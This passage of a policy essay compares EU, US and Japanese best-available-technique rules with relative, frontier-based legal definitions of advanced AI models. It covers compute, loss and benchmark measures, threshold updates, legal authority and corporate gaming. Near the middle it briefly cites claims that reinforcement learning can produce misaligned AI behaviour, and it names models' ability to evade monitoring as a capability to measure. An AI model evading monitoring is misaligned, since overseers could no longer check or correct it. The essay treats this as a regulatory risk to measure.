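BAT conclusions generally give a range of emissions that plants achieve with the best available techniques in normal operation. For large existing boilers that burn hard coal, the range for nitrogen oxides is 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas, averaged over a year. For new boilers it is 65 to 85. The operator can choose any equipment that keeps the plant within the limit in its permit.

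National authorities then have four years from publication to revise the permits, and the plants must comply by the same deadline. The power stations had until August 2021, about ten years after the exchange of information began. Poland challenged the conclusions in court, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled them on procedural grounds but left them in force for the time being. The Commission adopted them again that November.

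The EU tried to speed up the process in 2024 with Directive 2024/1785, which amended the Industrial Emissions Directive. The exchange of information for each document may now last no more than four years, and the Commission aims to review every document every eight years. Permits can still be well out of date. Suppose the Commission publishes conclusions for an industry in 2030 and again in 2038. Authorities have until 2042 to update the permits, so in 2041 a plant may still be operating under the 2030 conclusions, which may rest on data collected in 2026. An authority that doesn't want to wait can set stricter conditions or rely on a technique that the conclusions do not yet describe.

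The amendment also requires authorities to set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve with BAT, and the operator has to analyse whether it could meet the strictest end of the range. Authorities used to set limits at the lenient end, according to EcoPolitic's *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution*. A coal plant that would once have received a limit of 150 might now get 90.

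An authority can still allow emissions above the range if, because of the plant's location or technical characteristics, the cost of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The authority must give its reasons for this exception in the permit and reassess it at least every four years. The Commission must write a standard method for comparing the costs and benefits, which should make it harder for one country to be much more generous than another. In an emergency, such as a severe energy shortage, an authority can relax the limits for three months and extend this once.

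### The American formula

American law identifies the best performers more exactly. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers toxic air pollutants such as mercury and hydrogen chloride. A plant generally has to be at least as clean as its peers, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court that reviews these rules.

For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as "the average emission limitation achieved by the best performing 12 percent". If an industry has fewer than 30 plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the best five. A new plant must match the best controlled similar plant. The EPA may not relax these minimum requirements, called floors, because of cost. It then considers whether plants could do better than the floor, taking cost into account.

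Suppose an industry has 50 furnaces, and the cleanest 12 per cent, or six furnaces, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant. Their average is 4, so the floor for existing furnaces is 4. The other 44 furnaces must reduce their emissions to that level, as must the two in the group that emit 5 and 7. A new furnace may emit only 2.

The floor depends on which plants the EPA has data for, because the 12 per cent refers only to plants "for which the Administrator has emissions information". The agency gathers much of this information with questionnaires (EPA, 2015). If it had data for only 25 of the 50 furnaces, including the cleanest, 12 per cent would be three furnaces and the floor would fall to about 2.7. If the cleanest furnaces were missing from the data, the floor would be too lenient.

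A plant's emissions also vary with the fuel, the weather and the state of the equipment, but the EPA usually tests a chimney only three times. A furnace that averages 4 will exceed 4 on many days. The agency therefore adds a statistical margin, called the upper prediction limit, so that a plant performing as well as the leaders can comply all the time. In the example, the legal limit would be somewhat above 4.

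The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years in the light of new practices and technology, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that it need not recalculate the floor from the best 12 per cent. If the six leading furnaces halved their emissions next year, the limit for everyone else could stay the same. Section 112 therefore uses a comparison to set the limit, which then works much like a fixed threshold.

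### Disputes over who is best

Brick makers, environmental groups and the EPA have argued over this formula for more than twenty years. For its first brick rule, in 2003, the agency proposed limits based on the cleanest large kilns. Companies replied that they could not all install the same equipment. Some, for example, had no sewer connection for the waste water from a wet scrubber. The EPA then based the limits on the second-best technology.

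In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole rule. The court held that a floor must reflect what the best plants actually achieve, even if others cannot match them. The EPA had also argued that some kilns were clean only because they happened to be near cleaner clay. The court rejected this argument because section 112 does not require a plant's low emissions to be deliberate.

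Judge Williams agreed but pointed out a paradox. The second stage, when the EPA considers cost, is supposed to produce limits stricter than the floor. But if a plant could meet the floor only at enormous expense, the floor is already stricter than anything the second stage could require. He suggested that the EPA could avoid the worst cases by dividing an industry into subcategories and finding the best performers in each.

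A company may, however, be able to move from one subcategory to another. McAvoy (2016), a brick maker, told a House committee that his company had cut its kiln's output from 12 tons an hour to just under 10. The cut made the kiln a small one and took it outside the 2003 rule.

The EPA published a replacement rule in 2015, after the Sierra Club sued to make it act. Companies that had obeyed the first rule were not necessarily ready for the second. Henry (2017), speaking for Henry Brick, called the standard a "moving target" and told a Senate committee that the company might have to rip out the equipment it had bought to comply in 2003.

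The new rule let each kiln choose among mercury limits set per ton of bricks, per hour or by concentration in the exhaust. The choice of unit can change how kilns rank, since a small kiln may emit little in an hour but a lot for each ton of bricks. Sentelle (2018), writing for the court in *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the EPA may use any reasonable measure of "best" but may not adopt several and let each company pick the most convenient. A frontier AI law that let developers choose whether to be measured by compute or benchmark scores would have the same flaw.

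A related problem arises when different plants are best at limiting different pollutants. The D.C. Circuit dealt with it in *American Forest and Paper Assn v. EPA* (2016), a case about boilers and waste incinerators. Suppose furnace A emits 2 units of mercury and 9 of dust, while furnace B emits 9 of mercury and 2 of dust. The EPA takes the best result for each pollutant separately, so a new furnace may emit only 2 units of each, although neither furnace meets both limits. Of 28 small incinerators in remote places, only two met all the limits for existing units, and none met all those for new ones.

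Companies complained that the EPA was holding them to a hypothetical plant assembled from the best parts of several real ones, but the court accepted the method. If the agency had to find the best plant overall, it could add up the emissions of every pollutant, but then a plant that emitted very little dust and a lot of mercury might set the standard for both. It could instead rank the pollutants by danger, but Congress had given it no guidance on how to do that. The EPA had also found no technical reason why a plant could not combine the necessary controls.

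An authority applying Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act could likewise identify the leading model in each field separately, so it would not have to weigh programming ability against ability in biology. It would still have to decide how many of those leaders a model must match, and the EPA's method would not help with that because a furnace must meet every limit.

The brick case, which also covered ceramics, included a dispute over the word "achieved". Kohler, which makes toilets and sinks, fitted a scrubber to one kiln in 2005 and shut the scrubber down in 2009. The EPA asked the company to switch it back on for a test, then counted the kiln among the five best. Kohler objected that no operating kiln performed that well. Sentelle replied that the kiln had achieved those emissions in the past, and the statute did not specify when a kiln had to achieve them. On similar reasoning, an AI model could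 still set the standard after its developer had withdrawn it.

The 2018 judgment sent parts of the brick rule back to the EPA, and in March 2025 the EPA opened a further review of the rule. Future challenges may be harder for the EPA to win because in several of these cases the court deferred to its reading of an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024. A filing in the ToxicDocs archive already argues that the EPA must reconsider its interpretation.

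### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan applies a similar idea to the energy efficiency of consumer products. Officials find the most efficient product on the market, the "top runner", and use it to set a target that manufacturers have to reach several years later. Each company has to meet the target with the weighted average of its products, as the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* explains, so products below the target can stay on sale. If the target is 5.0 and 60 per cent of the air conditioners a company sells are rated 5.5, the other 40 per cent can be cheaper models rated 4.5, because the average is 5.1.

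The target can differ from the current best. For small air conditioners, officials set the 2010 standard 3 to 4 per cent above the best product of 2005 because manufacturers and others in the discussions thought much progress was feasible, according to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*. A company that misses its target may be named publicly or receive an official recommendation, an order or a fine, according to *Japan’s Top Runner Programme*.

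The programme began in 1998 with nine product groups and now covers 31. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, has published figures comparing the improvements in efficiency with what officials had expected.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Electric rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
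| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Across 13 product groups, the average improvement was 48 per cent against an expected 35, according to bigEE, a website on energy efficiency. These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them the programme caused. Fuel prices and competition also push manufacturers towards efficiency, and we can't observe what would have happened in Japan without the programme. The targets may also have been easy, since cars and refrigerators improved twice as much as officials expected.

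Air conditioners had done much better in an earlier round. ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation centre, reports that the average small model delivered 3.01 units of heating or cooling per unit of electricity in 1997 and 5.05 in 2004, an improvement of 67.8 per cent. Officials then replaced this measure with one that covered a whole year of use, because the old one didn't reflect real conditions well enough. The smaller gain after 2005 may mean that manufacturers had already made the cheap improvements, although the change of measure makes the two periods hard to compare. (Companies can also distort such a scheme by agreeing to hold back, or by designing products to suit the test.)

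Manufacturers know a Top Runner target well before they have to meet it. In 2022 officials updated the air conditioner standards with targets for 2027 and 2029, as the IEA notes. This lead time suits manufacturers, who have to redesign compressors and retool factories. If an AI safety target had the same lead time, its tests and safeguards would have been designed for models several generations old by the time it took effect.

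### Critics and defenders

The American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made a well-known case against BAT in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985). They argued that uniform standards waste money. If removing a ton of sulphur costs one plant $200 and another $2,000, a regulator could get the same reduction for much less by having the first plant remove more. They preferred tradable permits, which plants with high costs can buy from plants with low costs.

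Ackerman and Stewart also objected that BAT gives companies little reason to invent anything better. A plant that meets its limit gains nothing under the rule by cutting emissions further, whereas under a trading system it could sell the permits it no longer needed. A company that develops a cleaner process may even end up worse off if regulators then require the process everywhere. The objection applies less to firms that make filters and scrubbers, since a stricter standard creates customers for them.

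Their third complaint was that the rules are hardest on new plants. The European limits for coal boilers follow this pattern, as does the furnace example, where a new furnace may emit 2 units and an old one 4. Looser limits for old plants make some sense because fitting new equipment into an old building is often expensive, but they also give an owner a reason to keep a dirty old plant running instead of replacing it.

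Regulators are also slow. The European rules for power stations took ten years from the first exchange of information to the permit deadline, and American brick makers waited twelve years between the first rule and its replacement. Litigation and the EPA's failure to act largely caused the brick delay, so better drafting might have avoided part of it. The European timetable includes four years for permits because thousands of plants cannot all order and install equipment at once.

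The main defence of BAT is that regulators can use it without knowing exactly how much harm each pollutant does. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000) that such standards had worked better than the alternatives because agencies could write and enforce them with the information they could get. Before 1990, section 112 required the EPA to set limits that protected health with an "ample margin of safety". In two decades the agency regulated only seven pollutants. Congress then switched to the best-performer formula and listed 189 pollutants.

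The EPA used both approaches in its 2015 brick rule, which allows an unusually direct comparison. For metals such as mercury, it used the best-performer formula. For acid gases, it set limits based on health, which required it to establish that the gases posed no cancer risk. Sentelle rejected those health limits, partly because the agency had inferred safety from a lack of research. He also rejected some of the limits for metals but upheld the general statistical method behind them. The agency could measure chimney emissions much more easily than it could prove a gas harmless.

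A BAT standard has a corresponding weakness, since a plant can be as clean as the best and still be unsafe. If all 50 furnaces were filthy, the average of the top six would be filthy too. Both legal systems therefore add a second test. The EPA must check for remaining health risks within eight years of setting a standard. European authorities must impose stricter conditions than BAT where an environmental quality standard, such as a limit on pollution in the surrounding air, requires them.

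### State-of-the-art duties for AI developers

The EU AI Act already uses "state of the art" in conduct rules like these. Article 8 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to meet safety requirements, taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" suggest the least demanding tier in the Kalkar decision, which is based on what most practitioners accept. A technique that only one laboratory uses would probably not qualify.

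Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The requirements that tests be standardised and reflect the state of the art can conflict, because by the time a committee has standardised a test, researchers may have found a better one. A developer would then have to decide whether the standardised test still reflects the state of the art.

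The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means roughly what developers of these models accept as the best ways to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. The chapter's definition of the state of the art is therefore much more demanding than Article 8. A company that tests its models as well as its competitors do may have reached best practice and still be behind the state of the art.

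The AI Act's "state of the art" is also a harder standard to apply than BAT. A cement company can look up numerical ranges in the BAT conclusions for its industry, but the AI Act has no equivalent process for turning the state of the art into binding ranges. The European procedure for handling commercial secrets might be worth copying. Laboratories could report their safety methods to the AI Office in confidence, and the office could publish an anonymised survey of what worked. Without something similar, a developer may not know about a rival's better safeguard, and the BAT definition would not count a technique that the operator could not reasonably access.

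An AI reference document would need a much faster schedule than an industrial one. A faster schedule is feasible because a developer can often change a test or a filter in weeks, while a power station may need years to install a scrubber. The four years that European plants get to comply would make little sense for software.

All of these duties follow the frontier of safety practice, while a definition of frontier AI follows the frontier of capability. The two can move separately. If a company releases a model that is far better at chemistry but tests it with last year's methods, only the frontier of capability has moved. If a university then publishes a much better way to detect dangerous chemistry skills, developers may have to improve their tests even though no model has become more capable.

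Progress also has opposite effects under the two kinds of rule. When the best factories become cleaner and regulators update the standard, other factories have to do more. Under a relative definition, the threshold rises as the best AI model becomes more capable, so developers whose models fall below it have to do less.

The environmental laws avoid this effect because their coverage does not depend on the best performer. The Industrial Emissions Directive lists the activities it regulates, many with a minimum capacity, so a coal plant remains covered when someone builds a larger one. Section 112 applies its strictest rules to any site that could emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined, and Top Runner covers a list of products.

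## Whether regulators and developers can apply a relative definition

An inspector can tell whether the law covers a power station by looking at that power station. Under a relative definition of frontier AI, nobody can tell whether the law covers a model without also knowing something about the best model, which usually belongs to a competitor. Supporters of such a definition therefore have to defend four claims:

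1. Somebody can work out which model is the most advanced.
2. The regulator and other developers can see how advanced it is.
3. A developer can learn where the threshold is before it trains a model.
4. Some authority has the legal power to move the threshold.

The claims are easier to defend separately than together, because a developer gets the best measures of a model's capabilities last.

### Which model is the most advanced

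A ranking by training compute depends on the accuracy of the compute figures. Grok 4 still had the largest known training run in September 2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than a fifth as much compute, and often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December. His remarks appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A rule set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute might therefore miss some of the best models of 2026.

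Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of what a model has learned. In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. The loss is about 0.69 if p is always one half and about 0.11 if p is always nine-tenths. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale (e raised to the power of the loss).

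In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He also proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Those limits would be fixed numbers, but a relative definition could use the same measure by covering every model whose loss is within a set distance of the lowest.

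The differences in loss between models are small, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Almost any margin wide enough to allow for measurement error would have put the two in the same class.

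OpenAI measured these losses on a small sample of code from its own codebase. To compare companies, a regulator would need a common sample that none of them had used in training, and would have to keep it secret. It would also have to correct for differences in how companies split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and the second is already past Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem.

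A harder problem is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that frontier AI laws assumed progress would come mainly from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The omission was Kaplan's first objection when he replied to Pachocki for Anthropic. His figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes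 much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A scope rule would probably push companies less, because it gives them extra duties for a model but does not stop them from building it. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

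Combined benchmark scores do reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, because they come from tests of the finished model, but they are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law had covered every model within 10 points of GPT-6 Astra's 166, the threshold of 156 would have fallen inside that interval, and the regulator could not have said confidently whether the law covered Gemini 3 Pro.

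Testers find it hardest to tell the most capable models apart. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough that the model failed them and had often only guessed how long a human would need for those tasks.

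METR later added longer and more open-ended tasks, but the problem remained. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A regulator that combined such tests into one score would have to decide how much weight to give judgment relative to coding, and the choice could change which model leads.

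Even on a single test, the leader can depend on the setup. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent, according to figures that Mowshowitz collected in two other posts in November 2026. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 per cent. A law might cover models with at least 80 per cent of the leader's score. If only the standard setup counted, the threshold would be about 63 per cent and the law would cover both models. If each company could submit its best result and Anthropic had only the standard one, the threshold would be 80 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 would fall one point below it. Requiring a single setup would prevent this, but companies would then argue about whose model it favoured.

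Experts can still recognise the frontier, and hardly anyone would leave either Astra or Fable 5.2 out of the leading group. They disagree about the order within that group and about models some distance behind it. Regulators setting a legal threshold have to decide which of those trailing models it covers. Setting the threshold well below the frontier helps, because mistakes then affect weaker models, for which it usually matters less whether the law applies.

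### Models that outsiders cannot see

The most advanced model may not be on sale. Anthropic's chart of its own progress ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November. Both companies published these charts voluntarily, and a competitor with a better model had no obligation to do the same.

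If legislators want to supervise models that break new ground, there is a case for counting an unreleased model as the reference point, since the most advanced model is the best one in a laboratory, released or not. But counting it raises the threshold for everyone else. In the invented market with models A to G, counting an unreleased G would free B and C from their duties, even though the public would have as much reason to worry about them as before.

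A better solution is to use the best released model as the benchmark but apply the duties to unreleased models too. An internal model that beats everything on the market would then be covered automatically. Applying the law would only require knowing whether each laboratory's own model exceeds a public threshold, not which laboratory has the best model.

Even for released models, McCandlish's remarks suggest that outsiders have misjudged how much compute went into training. A law with a compute-based definition therefore needs to require developers to report their training compute to the regulator. Developers below the threshold, or at least those anywhere near it, would also have to report, because otherwise the regulator would depend on each company's own view of whether the law applied.

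Companies may cooperate with such checks and still resist publication. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. A regulator could receive such evidence in confidence, as the European Commission does with factories' trade secrets. But publishing the threshold could still reveal how much compute the largest model used. If the law sets the threshold at a tenth of that compute and the regulator publishes 2 × 10^26, every competitor learns that somebody has trained a model with 2 × 10^27. Rounding the figure or counting only released models would hide some of this.

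California is building part of a system for outside checks. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom had just signed legislation on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks and on regulating AI auditors. State recommendations in November went further, calling for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testers with that access would know about unreleased models at the companies they inspect, but they might not discover a very capable model at a company the state did not know about.

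### Learning the threshold before training

Suppose a company starts a 100-day training run in January and a rival releases a much larger model in March. Under a purely relative definition, the threshold would move before the company finished training, because of a rival's decision that the company could neither see nor influence.

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict test, partly because businesses can study the law beforehand and may be able to ask the authorities what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. A law that simply imposed duties on developers of any model that "matches" the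 most advanced ones would still be open to challenge, especially if a developer faced a heavy penalty for guessing wrong. A formula with a published number would be quite precise, but developers may not be able to predict the number.

If the definition measures compute, a rival's larger model can only raise the threshold, so an unexpected change in a model's status is usually welcome to its developer. Benchmark indexes are less predictable, because an older model can move closer to the leader without being retrained when a statistician adds new tests and recalculates the scores.

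The measures also differ in what a developer can know before training. It can estimate compute, and it can forecast loss by training a series of small models and extrapolating their losses to the planned size. Kaplan notes that loss can in turn help to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that capabilities generally cannot be measured until training is over. A benchmark-based definition therefore suits duties that apply before release much better than duties that apply before training.

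An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, tried to avoid this problem. The May 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. A developer would have had to act on a reasonable forecast, but would not have broken the law just because the forecast was wrong. Enforcement would have been awkward, because the state would have had to prove what a reasonable company expected before the training run. The state Assembly later removed this test, after critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation.

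The most practical answer to the notice objection is for an authority to publish a figure once a year. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that predictable reviews, set procedures and consistent timelines would reduce the uncertainty of updates. They also argued that compute use varies by orders of magnitude between companies, so most developers will know which side of a compute threshold they are on.

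A statute might, for example, tell the authority to identify the largest released model on 1 October 2027, publish a threshold on 1 January 2028 and apply it to every training run that starts in the twelve months from 1 April. A model would keep the status it had when its run began. A company starting a run in January would therefore know its duties before training began, and a rival's actions in March would not change them.

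The drawback of this certainty is that a run starting at the end of March 2029 would be subject to a threshold based on a model from 18 months earlier. With leading compute growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the old leader's compute would by then be less than 1 per cent of the new leader's. Updating the figure every six months would cut the maximum delay to a year, and the drafters could also start with a larger fraction, as with any lagged threshold.

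A grace period would deal with the remaining surprises. If a small model turns out after training to be far more capable than its developer expected, the law could allow 90 days for paperwork, such as publishing a safety framework. Postponing urgent duties would make less sense. A company that has just found that its model can break into computer networks should protect the model from theft straight away.

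A relative definition with a threshold set once a year and a grace period works much like a fixed threshold that is regularly updated. It follows the state of the art more slowly than one that changes continuously, but developers can comply with it.

### Legal power to move the threshold

Someone has to calculate the yearly threshold and give it legal force. An American federal agency would normally do this through rulemaking with public comment, which is slow. If the rule is economically important enough, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews it, which typically adds several months. After publishing the final rule, the agency usually has to wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. An annual threshold could be out of date by then.

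An agency can move faster by skipping steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023, when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. It is less clear that a court would accept this justification every year for a predictable update. Congress can avoid this problem by exempting the figure from public comment and OIRA review, or by setting a firm deadline. If the statute already contained the formula, the public would lose little, because only the data would be left to comment on.

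The statute would have to give the agency this power explicitly, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after *Loper Bright* (2024). *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued because they thought motors over 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would choose the reading it found more convincing. If Congress regulated "the most advanced models" and said nothing more, a judge could end up deciding how close to the leader a model has to be to be covered.

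Permission to update a single number may not be enough. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations a second it could theoretically perform. Officials raised the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster, but eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls achieved very little. An agency that could change only a compute threshold would have the same problem if compute stopped tracking capability. It would need permission to switch to loss, benchmark scores or a measure not yet invented.

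Very broad permission carries a different risk. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give its legislative power to an agency, but it can let the agency make rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently. It has used the doctrine to strike down only two statutes, both in 1935, and it kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Gorsuch had proposed a stricter test in 2019, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. A relative formula should pass even that test if Congress itself chooses the measure and the fraction, because the agency would only have to find out how large the largest model is.

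Under a relative definition, a company that releases a larger model can move the legal threshold for its competitors. It does so by changing a fact to which Congress has attached a consequence, much as operators of the cleanest furnaces do under the Clean Air Act. An opponent might object that this gives private companies power over their competitors, as in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. That law differed because it let the producers and miners decide what the rule should be.

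The major questions doctrine is a more realistic threat. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency may decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with very little compute. If the agency then added a capability test, a sceptical court might find that Congress had never clearly authorised so large a change, even though the statute told the agency to update its technical conditions.

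Congress could reduce this danger by listing the measures an agency may use and stating the purpose of any update. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that would limit any updated definition to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a specified risk. Courts could use such a clause to judge how far Congress meant the agency to go, and it would reassure companies that a law on extreme risks will not spread to ordinary chatbots. A fallback definition is also useful. Under the final text of SB 1047, the threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force after January 2027 until the responsible agency adopted a new one, so a missed deadline would not have left the state without a definition.

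The European Commission faces fewer obstacles. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission amend only the law's non-essential elements, and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Under the AI Act, Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. An annual update would fit easily within that timetable.

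The Commission can clearly use its power to amend the AI Act's thresholds to set a new number. It is less certain that it could replace the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the largest model's compute, because the threshold would then change without a further act for Parliament and the Council to examine. Issuing a new number each year would be legally safer. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, possibly including pretraining loss. It cannot use this power to rewrite Article 3(64), so it could explain in guidelines what "match" means there but could not set a binding margin for it.

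California's regulators can only advise. The Department of Technology's first yearly assessment under SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027, and the department does not appear to have published one yet. The recommendations of 18 November 2026 came from a separate process, in which the state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts under Newsom's executive order. They include independent testing, baseline standards set by the state, emergency powers to shut down dangerous models and authority to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California lists no change to the definition of a frontier model, although such powers would make it much more important which models the law covers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published the same month, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat which companies the rules should cover as one of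 the choices California still has to make.

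## Whether companies can game a relative definition

Developers can plan around any published threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls below a limit of 10^26, whether a statute or a formula sets that limit. A relative definition also tempts companies to influence the limit itself, because it depends on what the leading company does. A company might hold back to avoid setting a harder standard, try to move the reference point, hide its best result or agree with competitors not to advance.

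The EU's rules are only months old, so most of the evidence comes from factories, cars and banks.

### Staying just below the threshold

Japan sets fuel-economy targets for cars by weight. The target falls in steps as weight rises, so adding a few kilograms can move a car to an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for unusual clusters of cars at the weights where a new step begins. They estimated that manufacturers had made 10 per cent of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated the cost of the extra weight at $1 billion a year, based on the value of the lives lost.

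Steps in a weight-based standard encourage gaming because an extra kilogram gains a manufacturer a lot at the edge of a step and nothing in the middle. AI thresholds have a similar edge, since crossing one takes a developer from none of the duties to all of them. Capability rises slowly with compute, so cutting a training run's compute by 5 per cent usually makes little difference to the model. Some developers are therefore likely to cluster just below the threshold, whether it is fixed or relative.

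A threshold published a year ahead also lets developers work out how much to scale back a model to stay just below it. This would be harder if the threshold moved continuously.

### When today's result becomes tomorrow's target

Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after the factory met or beat it, which weakened the manager's reason to try (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs a higher reward now against a harder target later.

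Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year in normal hours and up to 120 with overtime, which costs 40 cents per extra unit. The planner pays a bonus of $1 for every unit above the target and deducts $1 for every unit short of it. The target for year 1 is 100.

| Target for year 2 | Output in years 1 and 2 | Total bonus | Overtime | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 120, 120 | $40 | $16 | $24 |
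| Equals output in year 1 | 120, 120 | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| Equals output in year 1 | 100, 120 | $20 | $8 | $12 |

With a fixed target, the factory does best by producing as much as it can in both years, but if the target is based on the previous year's output, it earns three times as much by holding back in year 1.

A gentler ratchet would avoid this. Let the planner raise the target by a fraction λ of the amount by which the factory beat it. An extra unit in year 1 then brings in $1, costs 40 cents to make and loses the factory λ dollars in year 2. It is worth making if

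1 − 0.4 − λ > 0

which means that λ has to be below 0.6. A planner who adds half of the excess to next year's target still gets 120 units in both years.

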